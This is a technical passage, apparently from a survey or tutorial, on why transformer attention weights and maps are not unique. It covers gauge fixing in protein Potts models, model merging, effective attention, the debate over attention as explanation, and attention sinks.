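The results so far assume that the hidden vectors θ have mean zero. In *The Initialization Determines Whether In-Context Learning Is Gradient Descent*, Xie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) consider a nonzero mean θ₀, for which it makes sense to start the gradient step from θ₀ instead of zero. They prove that a linear attention layer cannot in general match this step, however many heads it has, and that the lowest possible loss is the same with d + 2 heads as with d + 1. The obstacle is that the prediction after a step from θ₀ contains the term θ₀·x_q, which does not depend on the examples, while every term of the layer's prediction does.

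However, d + 1 heads can come close to gradient descent. For uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, one head can compute the gradient step on yᵢ − θ₀·xᵢ. The other d heads can together compute θ₀·x_q times the average of ‖xᵢ‖²/d, and that average is close to 1. By our calculation, the expected squared error is 2‖θ₀‖²/(nd) above that of gradient descent. For ten examples in ten dimensions, this is 0.02‖θ₀‖², compared with 0.52‖θ₀‖² for the single hand-built head. Xie and colleagues still saw a gap in their experiments. If such a gap is large, training is a more likely cause than the architecture.

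They also state that, with infinitely many examples, the loss has no non-trivial stationary point unless θ₀ = 0. This cannot be right when the query token ends in zero, because Ŝ is then exactly the identity and the hand-built weights with η = 1 have zero loss. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett make a similar calculation for long prompts and note that it holds for any θ.

As a remedy, Xie and colleagues replace the zero in the query token with a trainable guess g·x_q. With g = θ₀, a single head can take the gradient step from θ₀. They conjecture that this is the global minimum. With the new token format, the last row of C now has an effect, but the first d rows can compensate for any change in it.

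### What a match with gradient descent supports

If the entries that affect the prediction agree up to λ, the trained layer and the hand-built one make the same prediction for every prompt of n examples. Matching weights therefore imply a shared input–output rule for a single linear layer.

Gradient descent is one of several correct descriptions of that rule. Von Oswald and colleagues note that the rule is also a form of kernel smoothing, which averages the answers with weights based on similarity to the query. One step from zero also does not identify the loss that the layer supposedly descends. The loss −(1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ(v·xᵢ) has the same gradient at v = 0 as the squared error, so descent on the two losses differs only from the second step on.

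Von Oswald and colleagues tested further steps by applying one trained layer up to 50 times, with its output scaled by 0.75. The loss fell just as it did for gradient descent. This supports the squared-error description, but the result also depends on weights that training did not constrain. When the layer updates an example token, yᵢ is not zero, so the last row of C affects the scores. The other columns of W can also change the inputs before the next round. These entries must be close to zero for the test to succeed, and small starting weights would keep them there. A layer with large random entries there could make the same one-step predictions but fail when applied repeatedly.

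Matching weights also do not guarantee the same computation if the architectures differ. Ahn and colleagues replaced negative attention scores with zero, as ReLU does. For uncorrelated inputs, they found a global minimum where C and W have the same form as in linear attention. But this layer ignores about half of the examples for each query, so it does not take a gradient step on all of them.

Agreement in predictions alone is weaker evidence, because different algorithms can make the same predictions on the training distribution. If every prompt contains d perpendicular inputs of length one, the sum of all yᵢxᵢ is θ, so one gradient step with η = n gives the same answer as least squares. With normally distributed inputs and very long prompts, a preconditioned step also comes close to least squares. If all inputs are then doubled, least squares still predicts correctly, but the trained linear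 layer's predictions are about four times too large.

The match is also weak evidence of which task a layer was trained on. Mahankali and colleagues proved that, under symmetry assumptions, the best layer still takes a gradient descent step for linear regression when the answers come from random neural networks instead of linear functions.

Larger models may work differently. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett found that linear layers failed when the input distribution changed, even after training on prompts with varied covariances, whereas large nonlinear transformers performed better. For models with several layers, Xie and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in which the progress from layer to layer resembled gradient descent less than it did Newton's method, which also uses curvature. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their account to explain only part of in-context learning.

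## How to read or compare weights that are not unique

Von Oswald and colleagues had to divide out the scale λ before their trained and hand-built weights looked alike. In other layers, other changes to the weights leave the function the same, and we need to know which ones before drawing conclusions from the entries of a learned matrix.

### A test for claims about weights

A claim about what a layer computes is reliable only if it holds for every equivalent setting of the weights. If it holds for some of these settings but not others, it describes the particular weights that training happened to produce.

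Take the earlier linear layer with three one-hot tokens and one output. These are its two equivalent settings and their shared pair-effect table:

| | First setting | Second setting | Pair effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1's row | 1, 2, 0 | 2, −2, 0 | 2, 2, 0 |
| Token 2's row | 0, 1, 4 | 0, −1, 2 | 0, 1, −4 |
| Token 3's row | 2, 0, 2 | 4, 0, 1 | 4, 0, −2 |
| Values of tokens 1, 2, 3 | 2, 1, −1 | 1, −1, −2 | |

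We can now check some claims of the kind that people make about attention weights:

| Claim | First setting | Second setting | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 attends more to token 2 than to itself | 2 against 1 | −2 against 2 | no |
| Token 1's value is larger in size than token 3's | 2 against 1 | 1 against 2 | no |
| Token 2 affects token 1 more than it affects itself | 2 against 1 | −2 against −1 | yes, for sizes |
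| Token 2 has no effect on token 3 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Token 3 lowers the output at token 2 by 4 | 4·(−1) | 2·(−2) | yes |

The first claim compares scores along a row. In a heat map of the first setting, token 2 would stand out in token 1's row, even though tokens 1 and 2 have exactly the same effect on token 1.

The third claim compares scores down a column, which can change only by a shared factor. For token 2, that factor is negative in the second setting, so the largest score becomes the smallest. We can still compare the scores' absolute sizes, but we need the token's value to know whether the token raises or lowers the output.

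Which comparisons are safe depends on the possible inputs. If tokens can be any real vectors, a single head normally has only one free factor for the whole matrix C, so comparing entries along a row is as safe as comparing them down a column.

A quick way to find unsafe claims about weights is to change the weights at random in ways that preserve the function, then check whether each claim still holds. A claim that passes may still be unsafe, because the list of known function-preserving changes may be incomplete, as it is for networks with residual connections. Proving that a claim is safe requires expressing it in terms of invariant quantities.

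The test applies only to claims about a layer's function. Other questions do depend on the actual weights, such as how much rounding them reduces a model's accuracy or how the model will respond to further training.

### Computing invariant quantities

One remedy is to compare only invariant quantities. For linear attention with a fixed vocabulary, this means multiplying each token's scores by its value and comparing the resulting pair-effect tables, as Ustaomeroglu and Qu did in their collision experiment. Comparing the score matrices directly can be misleading. In the example, the squared differences between the two score matrices add up to 30, and so do the squared entries of the first matrix. By this measure, the equivalent matrix is as far from the first as a matrix of zeros is.

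For a single head on arbitrary real tokens, comparing the score matrices up to scale is enough. One can multiply matching entries of C and C′, add the products, and divide the absolute value of the sum by ‖C‖·‖C′‖. The result is 1 exactly when one matrix is a multiple of the other. But it is only 0.5 for the two equivalent matrices above, because it accounts for one free scale and the one-hot vocabulary allows three. A quantity that is invariant for one kind of layer can therefore make equivalent weights in another kind look different.

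With several heads and real tokens, we can compare the coefficients p of the cubic features, which are equal exactly when the functions are equal. But the distance between these coefficients depends on the units of the inputs, so *Learning Linear Attention in Polynomial Time* goes too far in calling it "essentially the only meaningful metric" that does not depend on a dataset. In the running example, three of the coefficients were 2, 3 and 1. If we express the second input coordinate in units ten times smaller, they become 2, 0.3 and 0.01, and a difference in the third becomes a hundred times smaller.

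When we know which inputs matter, a better distance is the mean squared difference between the outputs, which is qᵀΛq for a coefficient difference q. In the associative-memory experiment with perpendicular keys, the three features coincided, so the coefficients (1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 0) gave the same outputs. Their distance is 1.41 by the first measure and zero by the second.

Invariant quantities can also be very numerous. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion pair effects for each output, so in practice one would compute them only for selected tokens.

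### Choosing a canonical form

The other remedy is a rule that picks one representative from each equivalence set. The rule gives identical matrices for two equivalent layers, but some features of those matrices come from the rule itself and are easy to mistake for findings.

For one-hot tokens with one output, a rule has to fix one scale per token. Here are three possible rules, all with positive values, applied to the example:

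| Rule for each token | Token 1's score for itself | Token 1's score for token 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value equal to 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1 |
| Value and score column have equal norms | 0.95 | 1.34 | 1.41 |
| Score column has norm 1 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 2 |

All three layers compute the same function, and token 1's scores have a precise meaning in each. Under the first rule, C is the pair-effect table, so the scores are effects. The third rule divides each effect by the overall strength of the token that causes it, and the second rule, balanced norms, divides by the square root of that strength. Token 1's score for token 2 is higher under the third rule because token 2 has weaker effects overall and a larger share of them falls on token 1. The mere claim that "token 1 attends twice as much to token 2" is therefore ambiguous, because its meaning depends on the rule used.

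Balanced norms are convenient in practice because long training with weight decay and plain gradient descent already brings a layer close to this form, apart from the signs.

A common way to choose separate query and key matrices is to use the singular value decomposition C = U Σ Vᵀ, where U and V have perpendicular columns of length one and Σ is a diagonal matrix of singular values in decreasing order. Setting W_Q = U Σ^½ and W_K = V Σ^½ removes the free matrix G. In the two-dimensional running example, the first column of W_Q is (1.47, 0.35) and the first column of W_K is (1.29, 0.80). Flipping the signs of matching columns together still leaves C unchanged, so the rule also needs a sign convention.

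The singular value decomposition presents a head as a ranked list of terms with perpendicular directions, but the head's function depends only on the sum of those terms. If a head combines two features whose directions are not perpendicular, the decomposition cannot show both features' actual directions. The directions are also unstable when singular values are nearly equal. For example, the matrix with rows (1.01, 0) and (0, 1) has singular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). The matrix with rows (1, 0.01) and (0.01, 1) is almost the same, but its singular directions are rotated by 45 degrees.

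Per-token scaling causes a further problem in linear attention. Suppose that each of three one-hot tokens affects only itself, with strength one. C can then have diagonal entries 4, 1 and ½, with values ¼, 1 and 2. The first token looks dominant from the singular values of C, although all three are equally strong. One has to fix the token scales before decomposing C.

Heads need an order too, and they can be sorted by strength. In a linear layer, strength should be measured by ‖C_h‖·‖W_h‖, because ‖C_h‖ alone changes with the head's free scale. A head's position in this order has no meaning in the function. Sorting also works poorly for matching heads between two models, since the same two heads may have strengths 1.00 and 0.99 in one model and 0.99 and 1.00 in the other. Softmax heads with equal score matrices must be merged before sorting. Linear heads that can mix need a stronger rule,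 such as a singular value decomposition across heads, which may return more heads than the layer had.

### A precedent from protein models

Computational biologists have dealt with non-unique parameters for many years. They line up the related proteins of a family so that comparable positions share a column, then fit a Potts model, which gives a sequence s the score

Σᵢ hᵢ(sᵢ) + Σ_{i<j} J_ij(sᵢ, sⱼ).

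Here sᵢ is the amino acid at position i. The fields hᵢ describe preferences at single positions, and the couplings J_ij describe interactions between pairs of positions. More probable sequences have higher scores. Strong couplings often join positions that touch in the folded protein, so researchers use them to predict contacts.

The couplings are not unique. We can add a constant to J_ij(a, b) for one amino acid a and all b, and subtract it from hᵢ(a), without changing any score. Researchers call this a gauge freedom, a term from physics, and they call choosing a convention that makes the parameters unique "fixing the gauge". Martí-Gómez, McCandlish and Kinney (2026), in *Gaugefixer*, write that one must fix the gauge before interpreting parameters or comparing two models. Their software does this in seconds for models with millions of parameters.

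They illustrate it with sequences of one letter, A or B, whose activities are 0 and 2. A model with a constant and one parameter each for A and B fits these activities with (z, −z, 2 − z), in that order, for any number z. The zero-sum gauge requires the two letter parameters to add to zero, which gives (1, −1, 1). The constant is then the average activity, and the letter parameters are deviations from it.

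For couplings, the zero-sum gauge requires every row and column of J_ij to add up to zero. The strength of an interaction is usually the norm of J_ij, the square root of its summed squares. Two pairs of positions with two letters show why the gauge matters:

| Couplings for AA, AB, BA, BB | Norm | Zero-sum couplings | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 4 | 4 | 1, −1, −1, 1 | 2 |
| 5, 5, 0, 0 | 7.07 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

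The second pair has the larger norm at first, but its couplings depend only on the first letter, so a field can replace them and the pair has no interaction. *Efficient generative modeling of protein sequences using simple autoregressive models* (2021) explains that the zero-sum gauge minimizes the norm and leaves in the couplings only what fields cannot express. The usual procedure then subtracts an average-based correction from each norm, because researchers found that this improves contact prediction.

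Another option is to use the invariant J(A, A) − J(A, B) − J(B, A) + J(B, B), which is 4 for the first pair and 0 for the second in every gauge. Gauges here differ by added constants, as in softmax attention on one-hot tokens, whereas in linear attention they differ by constant factors.

Different gauges can also lead to different interpretations of the same protein. In *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships*, Posfai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fitted a pairwise model to antibody-binding measurements for nearly all 160,000 variants at four positions in the protein GB1. The model has 2,481 parameters and, by their formula, 238 redundant dimensions. In the zero-sum gauge, the natural sequence scores 4.47 above the average sequence, with 2.32 coming from single positions and 2.15 from pairs.

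The share of the natural protein's advantage that comes from interactions depends on the convention. It is almost half when parameters describe deviations from a uniform average over all sequences. In the wild-type gauge, another common convention, all parameters except the constant describe changes from the natural sequence, so every pair parameter of that sequence is zero. The two conventions give identical predictions, so the "almost half" figure needs to be stated with its convention.

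Posfai and colleagues also show that a penalty on squared parameters selects a gauge during fitting, much as weight decay selects among equivalent attention weights. Unlike gauge fixing, the penalty also changes the predictions.

Even with a fixed gauge, there is more than one way to turn couplings into contacts. *Influence of Multiple Sequence Alignment Depth on Potts Statistical Models* (2018) notes that researchers have proposed many rules for doing this. They can test these rules against measured protein structures, but someone interpreting attention weights in a language model rarely has comparable independent data to check against.

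### Reading contacts from attention layers

Some attention layers are closely related to Potts models. *Interpreting Potts and Transformer Protein Models Through the Lens of Simplified Attention* (Bhattacharya, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) studies factored attention, in which the attention between two positions is the same for every sequence in a protein family. The coupling between positions i and j is a sum over heads, and each head contributes its symmetrized attention weight for i and j times a table of amino-acid interactions. This table plays the role of the value matrix.

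To read contacts from this model, they multiplied attention by values, added up the heads, and treated the result as Potts couplings, instead of using the attention weights directly. This is the same step as computing a pair-effect table. They also penalised these couplings during training, so the penalty did not depend on how each head's contribution was factored into matrices.

The models were tested on 748 protein families. For a protein of length L, the score was the share of true contacts among the L strongest predictions between positions at least six apart. The median score was 0.46 for factored attention, 0.47 for Potts models and 0.48 for ProtBERT-BFD, a large pretrained transformer. The ProtBERT-BFD predictions came from the average attention of six heads selected for their accuracy at predicting contacts.

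A standard single attention layer did worse on families of every size. Bhattacharya and colleagues read its contacts from the attention, without the values. That may have lowered its accuracy, but the layer also had a different architecture, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reading method.

Models can predict contacts equally accurately and still have different couplings, because the contact map is a coarse summary of the couplings. The accuracy of factored attention stopped improving beyond 256 heads, but its couplings kept getting closer to those of the Potts model up to 512 heads. For one protein, factored attention with four heads got 78% of the top L/5 predictions right, compared with 86% for a Potts model with about 300 times as many parameters.

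Two other papers support the link between the models. *Mapping of attention mechanisms to a generalized Potts model* (2023) shows that a layer of factored attention has exactly the same form as the conditional distribution of a generalised Potts model, and that training the layer on data from such a model recovers the model's interaction matrix. *Direct coupling analysis and the attention mechanism* (Caredda and Pagnani, 2025) extracts contact maps directly from the parameters of an attention-based model that has notably fewer parameters than standard methods.

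### Why averaging equivalent weights can fail

People who merge models often average their weights, which tests a comparison more strictly than looking at a plot does. In the three-token example, averaging the two equivalent settings gives the values 1.5, 0 and −1.5. It also cancels token 2's scores for tokens 1 and 2, so the averaged layer ignores token 2. On the sequence 1, 2, 3, the averaged layer outputs 2.25 at token 1, while both original settings output 4.

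Averaging the pair-effect tables avoids this. The output is linear in the table, so the averaged table gives exactly the average of the two layers' outputs. If there is only one output, we can turn the averaged table back into weights by setting every value to 1, but with several outputs a single head may not be able to represent the table, because a token's averaged effects can point in different directions for different recipients.

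Maurya, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment*, describe the same problem for queries and keys. If two heads have the same C but their factors differ by an invertible matrix R, averaging the factors separately gives

¼ W_Q (I + R)(I + R⁻¹) W_Kᵀ.

If R rotates two-dimensional queries and keys by an angle θ, this is cos²(θ/2) times the original C. A quarter turn halves every score, and a half turn makes them all zero.

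Their method instead merges the products W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O, then uses a singular value decomposition to split each merged product into two balanced factors. It works through the network in order, adjusting each part to the activations from the parts already merged. A merged product can have a higher rank than the original heads, so one must either discard its smallest singular values or widen the heads.

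For 20 image classifiers, the merged model reached an average accuracy of 80.1% at the original width and 81.0% at double width. Plain weight averaging reached 61.1%, the best competing method 74.5%, and the separate classifiers 89.8%. But Maurya and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to merging in order, and only a smaller, consistent part to merging products. All the classifiers also started from the same pretrained model, which probably kept their coordinates similar, so the experiment is a weak test of how much non-uniqueness matters.

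For a language model with rotary position encoding, they merged only the value–output products this way. They treated queries and keys separately because no single C describes a rotary head.

### Aligning independently trained models

Models that started from different random weights need more preparation. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, consider three strategies, which match the models' activations on shared data, match their weights, or learn the alignment by optimisation. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, combine the last two:

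1. Absorb the gains of the normalisation layers into neighbouring weights.
2. Find the rotation and scale of the token vectors that bring the two models' weights closest together.
3. Pair the heads in each layer by comparing their query–key and value–output products, which do not depend on the coordinates inside a head.
4. Choose the invertible matrices inside each pair of heads, and pair the neurons of the feedforward layers.
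5. Keep the pairings fixed and adjust the rotations, scales and invertible matrices by gradient descent, so that random mixtures of the two models have a low loss.

None of these steps changes what either model computes. To measure success, Li and Shen move in a straight line from one set of weights to the other. The loss barrier is the highest loss along that line minus the average loss of the two models.

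| Model | No alignment | Steps 1–4 | Step 5 on one model | Step 5 on both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M (language) | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-1B (language) | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| ViT-Large (images) | 6.47 | 6.48 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

A barrier of 0.18 means that, in geometric mean, the worst mixture gives the correct next token about 16% less probability than the original models do. Without alignment, the probability is more than 500 times lower. The barrier also stayed low for Pythia models with 6.9 billion parameters, but it was much higher for OLMo-7B. Li and Shen suggest that training data, initialization and the course of optimisation may matter in addition to size.

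Making the weights as close as possible barely lowered the barrier in these tests, and slightly raised it for Pythia-1B. A small distance between aligned weights is therefore poor evidence that two models work alike. Adjusting both models helped more than adjusting one, although Li and Shen prove that any pair of changes is equivalent to a single change to one model. The advantage must therefore come from easier optimisation.

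A low barrier does not show that paired heads have the same function. The rotation of 768-dimensional token vectors alone has 294,528 free parameters, and step 5 chooses them to make mixtures work on a particular kind of data. Claiming that a head in one model corresponds to a head in another would still require comparing their products, or their effects on the output, on data not used in the alignment.

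## Attention maps and weight matrices in softmax transformers

The function a softmax head computes on arbitrary real tokens determines both C and W. But people who interpret softmax transformers often look instead at a head's attention map, the L × L table of attention weights it produces for one input. Unlike C and W, the map depends on the input, so whether a head's output on one input determines its map is a separate question.

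### Different maps with the same output

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that it generally does not if the input is long enough. The output at position i is the sum Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ, where αᵢⱼ is the attention that position i gives to token j and vⱼ is the value of token j. Let d_v be the length of a head's value vectors before the output matrix. If L is larger than d_v, the L values cannot all be linearly independent. Some numbers n₁, …, n_L, not all zero, therefore satisfy

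Σⱼ nⱼ vⱼ = 0,

and adding them to a row of the map leaves the output unchanged. All such lists of numbers form the null space of the values, which has at least L − d_v dimensions.

The weights in each row of a softmax map must also be positive and add up to one. The fixed sum removes at most one free dimension, and positivity removes none, because softmax weights are never exactly zero and stay positive after a small enough change. In BERT, the language model that Brunner and colleagues studied, d_v is 64. An input of 128 tokens therefore leaves at least 63 free dimensions in every row of every map, and an input of 512 tokens leaves at least 447.

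For example, three tokens might have the one-dimensional values 0, 1 and 2. The entries of (1, −2, 1) sum to zero, and so do the values weighted by those entries, 1·0 − 2·1 + 1·2. If the first token's attention weights are (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), adding 0.2 times this list gives (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). The output is still 1, but the second token goes from receiving the most attention to receiving the least.

### Effective attention

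To remove this ambiguity, Brunner and colleagues subtract from each row of the map its component in the null space and call the remainder effective attention. In the example, both maps have the effective attention (0, 0.2, 0.4), which again gives the output 1. These weights no longer add up to one, and in other cases some are negative.

Effective attention is a canonical form, chosen because it has the smallest sum of squares among all lists of weights that give the same output. As with other canonical forms, some of its features come from the rule used to choose it. With one-dimensional values, effective attention is always proportional to the values, whatever the head attends to. In the example, the third token gets twice as much effective attention as the second because its value is twice as large, even though the first map gave the second token three times as much attention as the third.

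Brunner and colleagues compared raw and effective attention in BERT on Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. The two were identical for passages shorter than 64 tokens, and their correlation fell as the passages got longer. The separator token, which marks the end of each text segment in BERT's inputs, attracts a large share of the raw attention in the middle layers, but this peak disappeared from the effective attention. Sharp peaks at punctuation marks in the last layers also disappeared. Clark and colleagues had already suggested in 2019, based on gradients, that attending to the separator does nothing. A very small value vector for the separator would explain both findings about it, because if a token's value vector is exactly zero, all the attention it receives lies in the null space.

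However, such attention still affects the output indirectly through the softmax. In the map (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), the first token has value zero and no effective attention. Removing it from the sequence raises the other two weights to 0.75 and 0.25 and the output from 1 to 1.25.

*Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (Sun and Marasović, 2021) tested effective attention more widely, on BERT models trained for five language tasks. Sun and Marasović used a classifier to sort attention maps by their visual pattern. On a textual inference task, vertical stripes, which mostly reflect attention to marker tokens, made up 28% of raw maps but only 12% of effective ones. The share of block patterns, in which tokens attend within their own sentence, rose from 5% to 33%. The separator token no longer dominated effective attention, except when the task was to classify short film-review sentences.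 The short inputs may explain this exception, since raw and effective attention are the same below 64 tokens.

BERT's classification token, a marker at the start of the input, kept its share of attention in these tests. Brunner and colleagues had expected, from a single example, that it would lose attention too. Sun and Marasović also mention a simpler method by Goro Kobayashi and colleagues (2020), which multiplies each attention weight by the length of the transformed value vector. By that measure, the classification token contributes little. The two methods can disagree because a value vector can be short without being a combination of the others, and vice versa.

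In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) proposed a variant whose weights do add up to one, because it removes only null-space components whose entries add up to zero. Contrary to their claim, the result is not always a probability distribution, because some weights can be negative. In the three-token example, the weights (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) become about (−0.15, 0.33, 0.82). The variant still gives a unique list of weights for each output, but these weights can't be interpreted as shares of attention.

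### The map still depends on the queries and keys

A trained head's queries and keys produce exactly one attention map for each input. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, therefore argue that an alternative map with the same output should count only if some queries and keys could produce it. This requires the logarithms of the map's entries, after adding some constant to each row, to form a score matrix whose rank is at most the dimension of the key vectors.

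The test used film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens and a key length of 64. It included 1,000 alternative maps for each review, constructed at random from the null space. Every map required a score table with a rank above 64, so the head could not have produced it.

This is weak evidence that maps are unique, because a randomly chosen table almost never has low rank even if many low-rank tables exist. In the three-token example, even the smallest possible head, with one-dimensional queries and keys, can produce different maps that give the same output. Suppose the three keys are 0, 1 and 0. If the first token's query is 1.10, its attention weights are (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), and if its query is −0.69, they are (0.4, 0.2, 0.4).

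We can distinguish these two heads with a different input. If we drop the third token, the first head outputs 0.75 and the second outputs 0.33. The null-space argument therefore shows only that two attention maps, even very different ones, can give the same output on a particular input. The function on all inputs determines C and therefore every map.

For linear attention, Bhardwaj and colleagues proved that the rank limit does not remove the ambiguity. If the score table has rank r, we can choose r rows and write all the others as linear combinations of them. We can then add null-space components to those r rows and recompute the others with the same coefficients. The rank stays at most r, and the output is unchanged.

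They also propose making the values as long as the embedding, 512 numbers instead of 64. With this change, the null space in their film-review model remained empty for inputs of up to about 380 tokens. Accuracy across ten classification tasks was mostly similar or better, but longer values add parameters.

Even a unique attention map would not show which words a deep layer uses. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each input word contributes to the vector at each position in BERT. The word at a position accounted for a median of 31% of that position's vector after the first layer and 11% after the last. In the last two layers, another word contributed more at 30% of positions. A large attention weight on position j therefore means that the head uses a mixture of many words, which may not be mainly the word at j. A linear map trained on the last layer's vectors could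 still identify 93% of the original words.

### The dispute over attention as an explanation

Researchers were asking whether attention explains a model's predictions before most of them had moved to transformers. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, with one attention layer on top. They argued that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and changing the attention should change the prediction.

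The first test compared attention weights with gradients. Their rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, averaged 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on one set of newsgroup posts. In simpler networks that process each word separately, the correlation was about 0.65 on both.

The second test replaced the attention weights with a random shuffle of them, or with a very different set found by searching for one that barely changed the prediction. In one negative review, the original map highlighted the word "waste" and an alternative map highlighted "was", but the predicted probability of a positive review was 0.01 with both. Random shuffles of that review's weights changed the prediction by a median of only 0.006.

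Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that attention weights are not a separate part of a model. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text, without finding a trained network that would produce the changed weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also pointed out that this leaves a lot of freedom, because an average film review has 179 tokens and the classifier reduces them to a single number. This is nearly the same counting argument as the one about null spaces.

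In "Attention is not not Explanation", Wiegreffe and Pinter first replaced the learned attention with equal weights for all words. On two news datasets, this lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by less than 0.01. Such datasets cannot be used to test whether attention explains a model's predictions, because the models hardly need learned attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete adversarial networks to make the same predictions as the original with different attention. They succeeded, but the attention in these networks differed less from the original than Jain and Wallace's alternatives did.

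Finally, they gave fixed attention weights to a simpler network that sees each word without its context. If the weights contain real information about which words matter, this network should do better with them. Its F1 scores were:

| Source of the attention weights | Film reviews | Diabetes diagnosis | Anemia diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.863 | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.888 | 0.699 | 0.920 |
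| Original recurrent network | 0.905 | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Adversarial network | 0.700 | 0.503 | 0.932 |

The original weights were clearly more useful than the adversarial ones on the first two tasks, but not on the third. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can provide an explanation without being the only one. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that training such adversaries for question answering and textual inference failed to produce different attention. The original finding may thus depend on tasks in which many words indicate the same answer.

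Recent tests on language models have not settled the matter, partly because the results depend on the test method. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, kept the 20% of tokens with the most attention and checked whether they preserved the model's prediction better than random sets of the same size. For Llama-3.2 on a textual inference task, the most-attended tokens beat 86% of the random sets when the other tokens were deleted, but only 43% when the other tokens were replaced with words from other examples. For Qwen 2.5, the figure was 77% with either method. Across seven models and four tasks, the choice of method changed the conclusion in 5 of 28 cases.

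Attention can also be nearly the same whether a model succeeds or fails. In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a model is told not to use a certain word. In the hardest cases, the share of attention on the forbidden word in the instruction, averaged over heads, was 0.012 when the model avoided the word and 0.011 when it used it. A few heads could still have differed, but a map of average attention would not have predicted the outcome.

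### Tokens that draw much attention and contribute little

The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) defines an attention sink as a token that attracts a lot of attention but contributes little. The separator token in BERT is an early example. In most current language models, the sink is the first token.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measure the contribution of token j to the output oᵢ by

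(oᵢ · αᵢⱼvⱼ) / ‖oᵢ‖²,

where vⱼ now includes the output matrix. This number is large if the token gets much attention, has a long value vector and points in the same direction as the output. It is negative if the token works against the output. The contributions of all tokens add up to one.

This measure was compared with others by setting the values of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero and recording how much the model's predictions changed. On four language models, rankings by contribution identified the important tokens best, rankings by raw attention did worst, and rankings by attention multiplied by the length of the value vector fell in between. Sinks were excluded from these removals, so the advantage does not come only from discounting the first token. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) also finds that the most attended tokens do not form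 a fully coherent group by their contributions, even without the sink.

A token's share of the attention can be much larger than its contribution to the output. According to *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026), sinks among the image tokens of several vision-language models receive 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supply 3% to 16% of the length of the output vector. Removing their contribution hardly changes the output's direction.

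An attention sink can reduce a head's output even when it contributes nothing to the output itself. Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to a sink with value 0 and 10% to a token with value 10. The output is 1, all of it from the second token. Setting the sink's value to zero changes nothing, but removing the sink from the softmax gives the second token all the attention and raises the output to 10.

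A head that attends mainly to tokens with short value vectors has a small output, so the residual connection passes the token vectors on nearly unchanged, as *One Token Is Enough* (2026) explains. Cunningham and Muça Cirone describe attention sinks as active suppressors. In their measurements, the first token's value vector points against those of other tokens, so it also cancels some of what a head collects from many weakly attended tokens.

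Other results suggest that sinks differ between models. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports that turning head outputs towards the sink's value direction improved performance in models that process several kinds of media, which suggests that this direction carries useful information. By contrast, *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) finds that intervening on the tokens that receive the most attention in an image generator did not reduce image quality. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a sink with a long value vector can dominate the output at many positions.

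The length of a value vector is a reliable measure only after we multiply the vector by the output matrix. Suppose that before this step a sink has the value (0.1, 0) and an ordinary token has (0, 1). We can multiply the first column of the value matrix by 100 and divide the first row of the output matrix by 100. The sink's value becomes (10, 0), ten times as long as the other token's, and the head computes the same function. *One Token Is Enough* measures values within each head, before the output matrix, so its measure can change in this way. Weight decay tends to balance the two matrices, which may keep the distortion small in trained models, but including the output matrix removes it.

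### Why circuit analysis reads products of matrices

Circuit analysis tries to explain how parts of a network work together on a task. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage et al., 2021) recommends analyzing each attention head in terms of two matrix products. The query–key product C = W_Q W_Kᵀ determines where the head attends, and the value–output product W = W_V W_O determines what the head writes when it attends to a token.

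A head's behaviour depends on its four weight matrices only through these products, so a label such as "this query coordinate detects verbs" could be true of one set of weights and false of an equivalent one. A claim about the products avoids this problem if the model uses neither rotary encoding nor query–key normalisation.

The entries of C and W still depend on the coordinates of the token vectors, which a rotation can change throughout a network. In a one-layer model with attention only, Elhage and colleagues remove this dependence too. Let E be the embedding matrix, with one row per vocabulary item, and let U be the matrix that turns token vectors into predictions for the next token. Two tables then describe a head:

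- E C Eᵀ contains the score of every vocabulary item for every other,
- E W U contains the effect of attending to each item on the prediction of every possible next token.

A rotation of the token vectors cancels out in both tables. The first table is still not unique, because adding a constant to all the entries in a row doesn't change the softmax output. Each table has an entry for every pair of vocabulary items, but its rank is at most the head's inner width.

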